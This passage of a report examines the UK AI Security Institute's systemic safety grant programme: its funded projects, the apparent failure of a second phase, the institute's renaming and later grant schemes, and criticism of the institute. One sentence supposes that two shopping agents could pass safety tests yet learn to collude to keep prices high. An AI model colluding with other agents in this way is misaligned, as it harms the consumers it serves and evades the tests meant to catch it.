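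The other Oxford project near the boundary is Hawes's, with the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang studies hard choices, in which neither option is better overall but the two are not equal either. If two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but in a hard choice it may not. Software that ranks every option on a single scale cannot represent such choices. Hawes and Chang want to build decision-support AI that recognises hard choices and helps people work through them according to their own priorities.

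This work has a societal motivation because, as Hawes points out, more people now use AI for life-changing decisions. But the proposed remedy is a different kind of AI system. AISI itself describes the theme as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory", which is hard to reconcile with a programme about systems rather than models.

The two projects on groups of agents have a stronger claim to be systemic. AISI wanted to know how competition or collusion might arise among agents without anyone designing it. Two shopping agents might each pass every safety test and still learn to keep prices high when they deal with each other. However, the Edinburgh project's title includes "improving" the agents' behaviour as well as understanding it, which could mean changing the models.

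Du's project at King's is about cooperation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, which Du co-wrote, is about a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all would do better by cooperating. The paper is useful background to the project but not one of its results, because it came out in January 2025, before the grants began, and names other funders.

### Workers and investigators

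Neff's project, Work for AI Safety, relies on employees for information about AI risks. Claudine Tinsman, a researcher on the project, works with union leaders through the Trades Union Congress, the national federation of unions, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Claudine Tinsman*. They are designing a way for front-line staff to monitor the risks of AI at work. The approach makes sense for problems that a developer cannot see from outside the workplace, such as a scheduling tool that leaves too few people on a night shift. Its success will depend on whether employers act on what staff report.

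Macrae's earlier paper, *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, proposed air crash investigators ("tin kickers") as a model for governing AI, and the grant is for developing similar processes for systemic AI incidents. A biased diagnostic system could harm many patients across a health service, and a hidden flaw in how self-driving cars perceive the road could endanger people wherever the cars go. Investigating one such incident well could prevent many others. The American inquiry into the 2016 Tesla crash shows the value of looking beyond the driver's mistake. Systemic incidents may be harder to investigate, since there is often no wreckage and no single moment when the harm occurred.

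A search by project title and lead's name found no publication that credits the grant for Neff's, Macrae's, Du's or the Edinburgh games project. Such publications may still exist, because a paper's title can differ from its project's, as CrediBench's does almost entirely, and academic papers often appear well after a 12-month grant ends. It is unclear whether Newton's Tree and the remaining 12 projects have published results. Finding out would require checking UKRI's grant database and the teams' own pages.

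## What became of the second phase and how the programme was received

The AI Safety Institute told applicants in October 2024 that a second phase would follow and that the results of the first would help it decide what to fund. It gave no date or budget, and said only that more information about how grantees could get Phase 2 money would come "at a later date". The government had not guaranteed the remaining £4.5 million, since it had offered only "up to" £8.5 million.

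By late October 2026 there was no public sign that AISI had invited bids for a second phase. In the meantime the institute had changed its name and opened two other grant schemes, and the government had decided to move it to another department.

### The new name

Peter Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, nine days after the grants were due to start. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech".

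Ministers played down the change. Kyle said AISI's work "won't change", and told MPs in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, to explain who would deal with the excluded subjects. DSIT would cover bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce discrimination by AI. AISI would keep testing models, and Kyle said the country could not ignore risks from the models themselves as it deployed AI across the economy, society and critical infrastructure.

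That last point is close to the purpose of the grants, but neither Kyle's letter nor the press release mentions them. Most of the programme fitted the new remit well enough, since disinformation after a terrorist attack and a weakness in a telecoms network are both security problems. Bias is harder to separate out. Predictive policing, one of Dobbe's cases, involves bias, but it is also one of the clearest examples of a harm that nobody can fix by adjusting the model alone.

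AISI announced the 20 awards under its new name seven weeks later. They range well beyond national security, with projects on union training, courts and difficult personal decisions. No project title mentions bias, but the renaming may not be the reason, because AISI had planned to choose the winners in mid-January and may have done so before its remit changed.

### Did Phase 2 ever open?

The official pages suggest that the second phase did not go ahead. On its grants page, in text that dates from about mid-2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the application window has closed and that the 20 projects are under way. It gives the programme's objectives in the past tense and does not mention a second call. In August 2025, AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) still referred to unsuccessful applicants from "the Systemic Safety Phase 1 programme", so AISI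 had not formally dropped the idea of a second phase by then.

Parliament's records add little. In March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to strengthen AISI's capacity and resources. The question was not about Phase 2, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, described AISI's links to other countries and did not mention grants (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

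One commentary site gives a different account. A September 2025 update to *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024) says that DSIT had confirmed a second phase that July, with £4–4.5 million in new funding and a call for proposals expected in October. No known government page supports this, and other parts of the update are doubtful. It dates the awards to February 2025, but AISI announced them in April. It says that some projects had American co-leads, but AISI's list of awardees includes no American organisation. It also says that the first results had already shaped an official report in the summer of 2025, only months after the projects began. The claim about a second phase is best disregarded unless an official record turns up.

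AISI's web pages can be out of date. In October 2026 its home page still described the AI Security Institute as part of DSIT, three months after the government had announced that it would move. But a funding call needs publicity to attract applicants, and the first one left plenty of traces on university and trade websites. A second open call would probably have done the same. AISI could have given existing grantees more money without a call, though there is no evidence that it did.

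### Why it may have stalled

AISI has not publicly explained what happened to Phase 2. Timing may be part of the explanation. If the first results were to guide the second phase, AISI had to wait for 12-month projects that began in spring 2025 and would not finish until spring 2026 or later.

In July 2026 the government decided to split DSIT's work among other departments, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. AISI was to move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government. An enlarged culture department was to take responsibility for policy on telecoms and misinformation, and a new business department would oversee science and innovation. A second phase on the original model would therefore need departments to cooperate on matters that DSIT used to handle itself. The reorganisation can't explain why nothing happened before July 2026, but it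 gives AISI another reason to start afresh instead of reviving an old scheme.

It is also unclear what happened to the £4.5 million. AISI opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025, and SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* put its value at £5 million. The two sums are close enough to suggest that AISI redirected the money, but this could be a coincidence. DSIT's spending records would be the obvious place to check.

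### The grant schemes that followed

The Challenge Fund kept some of the systemic programme's concerns. Societal resilience is one of its four priority areas, and the AI Security Institute justifies the fund partly by the risk that AI failures could disrupt financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. The other three areas are closer to model safety and cover safeguards against misuse, human control over AI systems, and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). In UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, Ian Hogarth called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. The UK government presented the fund as part of AISI's "renewed security focus".

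If AISI divided the £5 million evenly among the four areas, resilience would get £1.25 million, less than a third of what the government set aside for Phase 1. AISI may have divided it differently.

The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025, is much larger and less closely related to the systemic programme. AISI and its partners started with £15 million in funding and awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, more than twice the maximum for a systemic grant.

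| | Systemic grants, Phase 1 | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Money | £4 million | £5 million | over £27 million |
| Size of each grant | up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who could lead | UK organisations, including companies | UK and foreign universities and non-profits | UK and foreign universities, non-profits and some companies |
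| Subject | society and infrastructure | four areas, including societal resilience | making AI systems behave as intended |

The Alignment Project's £27 million combines British public money with contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and several philanthropic funders. AI companies have a clear reason to support alignment research, since they can use the results to improve their own products. They have less to gain from research that helps courts or trade unions deal with AI. Systemic research therefore probably depends more on governments and charities, and it may suffer more when a government changes its priorities.

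The terms of the Challenge Fund are also harder on small organisations. AISI normally pays at the end of a project, once it has approved a final report, although it may agree to pay in stages for work already done. A large university can cover a researcher's salary for a year until it is paid, but a small charity may be unable to. Companies such as Newton's Tree, which leads one of the 20 systemic projects, cannot apply. AISI had wanted the systemic grants to reach groups it knew little about, and these terms make that more difficult.

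### The new money in 2026

AISI says on the Alignment Project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar scheme in 2026 but expects to run "further academic grant programs". The website does not give their subjects. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported in March that a second alignment round would open that summer, but AISI's own statement is the better guide.

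AISI probably has the funds for a second phase. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for AISI, about 14 times the systemic programme's maximum budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. It does not mention grants, though "research" could include them.

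The same package put money into several subjects that AISI had once suggested to applicants. It included £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find cyber vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. It also included £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", of which £25 million is a fund for companies and researchers working on AI and cyber-security. The government also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs, and £165 million for biosecurity.

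The British government is now spending far more on protecting society from AI than it offered through the systemic grants. The cyber centre is close to what AISI had in mind in 2024 when it wrote about using frontier AI to make infrastructure less vulnerable. It also addresses a subject missing from the titles of the 20 projects. But most of the new money is for threats the government has already identified, while the grants were meant to find out from outsiders what the threats were. There is no sign that the 20 projects influenced the new spending.

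### Praise and demand

Most of the public praise for the grants came when the government announced them. UKTN (2024) reported Donelan's comment that they would help AISI to be "proactive" in making AI a force for good. In the same report, Suzan Sakarya of the software company Jamf said that the grants showed the government's commitment to better AI security standards, and that cooperation between universities, government and business was critical. These comments are little evidence of the programme's quality, because AISI had not yet published the detailed rules or chosen any projects.

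The trade press mostly relayed the government's announcements. Computer Weekly covered both the first announcement and the opening of applications, but no outlet appears to have followed up on what happened to the rest of the money.

The number of applications is better evidence of interest. More than 300 teams applied within six weeks for about 20 grants, in a field whose name few of them had probably used before. According to Griffin, the Alignment Project later drew over 800 applications for larger grants open worldwide. The success rates were similar, at roughly one in 13 for the Alignment Project and one in 15 or lower for the systemic grants. But research money is scarce and the first application required only a rough budget, so many teams may have adapted ideas they already had. The response shows that researchers wanted funding for this kind of work, but it is weaker evidence that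 they thought AISI's approach was right.

### Criticism of the institute

Published criticism of the grants themselves is hard to find. The critics mostly wrote about AISI, and above all about its new name.

Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, made the most detailed case. He was "deeply concerned" that AISI had explicitly excluded bias, according to Say in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He accepted that governments must deal with threats to national security, but said that someone also had to study the effects of AI on inequality, jobs and the environment. He argued that the government had promised to tackle a range of such harms through AISI, and that it was unclear whether ministers still had a plan for them.

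The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objects instead to AISI's work with the defence ministry's laboratory. AI Now, an American research institute, sees the use of frontier AI in defence as a security risk in itself. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* went beyond the evidence in reporting that AISI would drop "the risks of AI", along with bias and free speech, in favour of cyber-security and crime. Kyle's letter, written ten days after the renaming, shows that AISI would still study serious risks from the models themselves.

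The letter also answers part of Birtwhistle's complaint, since it names other DSIT schemes that would deal with bias. The awards of April 2025 answer another part, since they went to projects on jobs, privacy and public services. When AISI announced them, it said that the programme aimed to increase "societal resilience to AI-related risks". AISI has also kept studying some effects on people, including how well chatbots persuade them, in research published in the journal *Science*.

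Later events give Birtwhistle's broader worry more support. AISI has apparently not repeated its only scheme devoted entirely to society's side of the problem, while its largest grants have gone to alignment. In October 2026, its home page gave "safeguards, alignment, and control" as examples of the solutions it works on. These are three of the Challenge Fund's four priority areas, and the list left out the fourth, societal resilience. The list is slight evidence by itself, but it is consistent with how AISI has distributed its grants.

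AISI faced other complaints in 2026. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. The following month Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. These questions about AISI's accountability and role in government are not evidence for or against a small grant scheme that had closed to applicants almost two years earlier.

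### No independent evaluation

Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the programme. AISI planned to monitor it through programme officers from AISI and EPSRC, who were to stay in regular contact with the grantees, help increase the projects' impact, and give AISI an overview of the projects' output. This arrangement is sensible for small grants, but it made the people who reported on the projects also responsible for helping them succeed. AISI does not seem to have published the overview.

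It is also hard to judge Phase 1 by AISI's own test, which was whether it found promising directions for larger grants. AISI may have found some and used them internally, but without a second round, outsiders cannot see which ideas it thought were worth more money.

An evaluator could still learn a good deal from the 62 shortlisted applicants who did not get a grant. If many of them carried out their projects with other money, the grants probably made less difference than the list of funded work suggests. The panel presumably preferred the stronger proposals, so the fairest comparison would be between applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off. AISI and EPSRC would have to give the evaluator the panel's scores for this.
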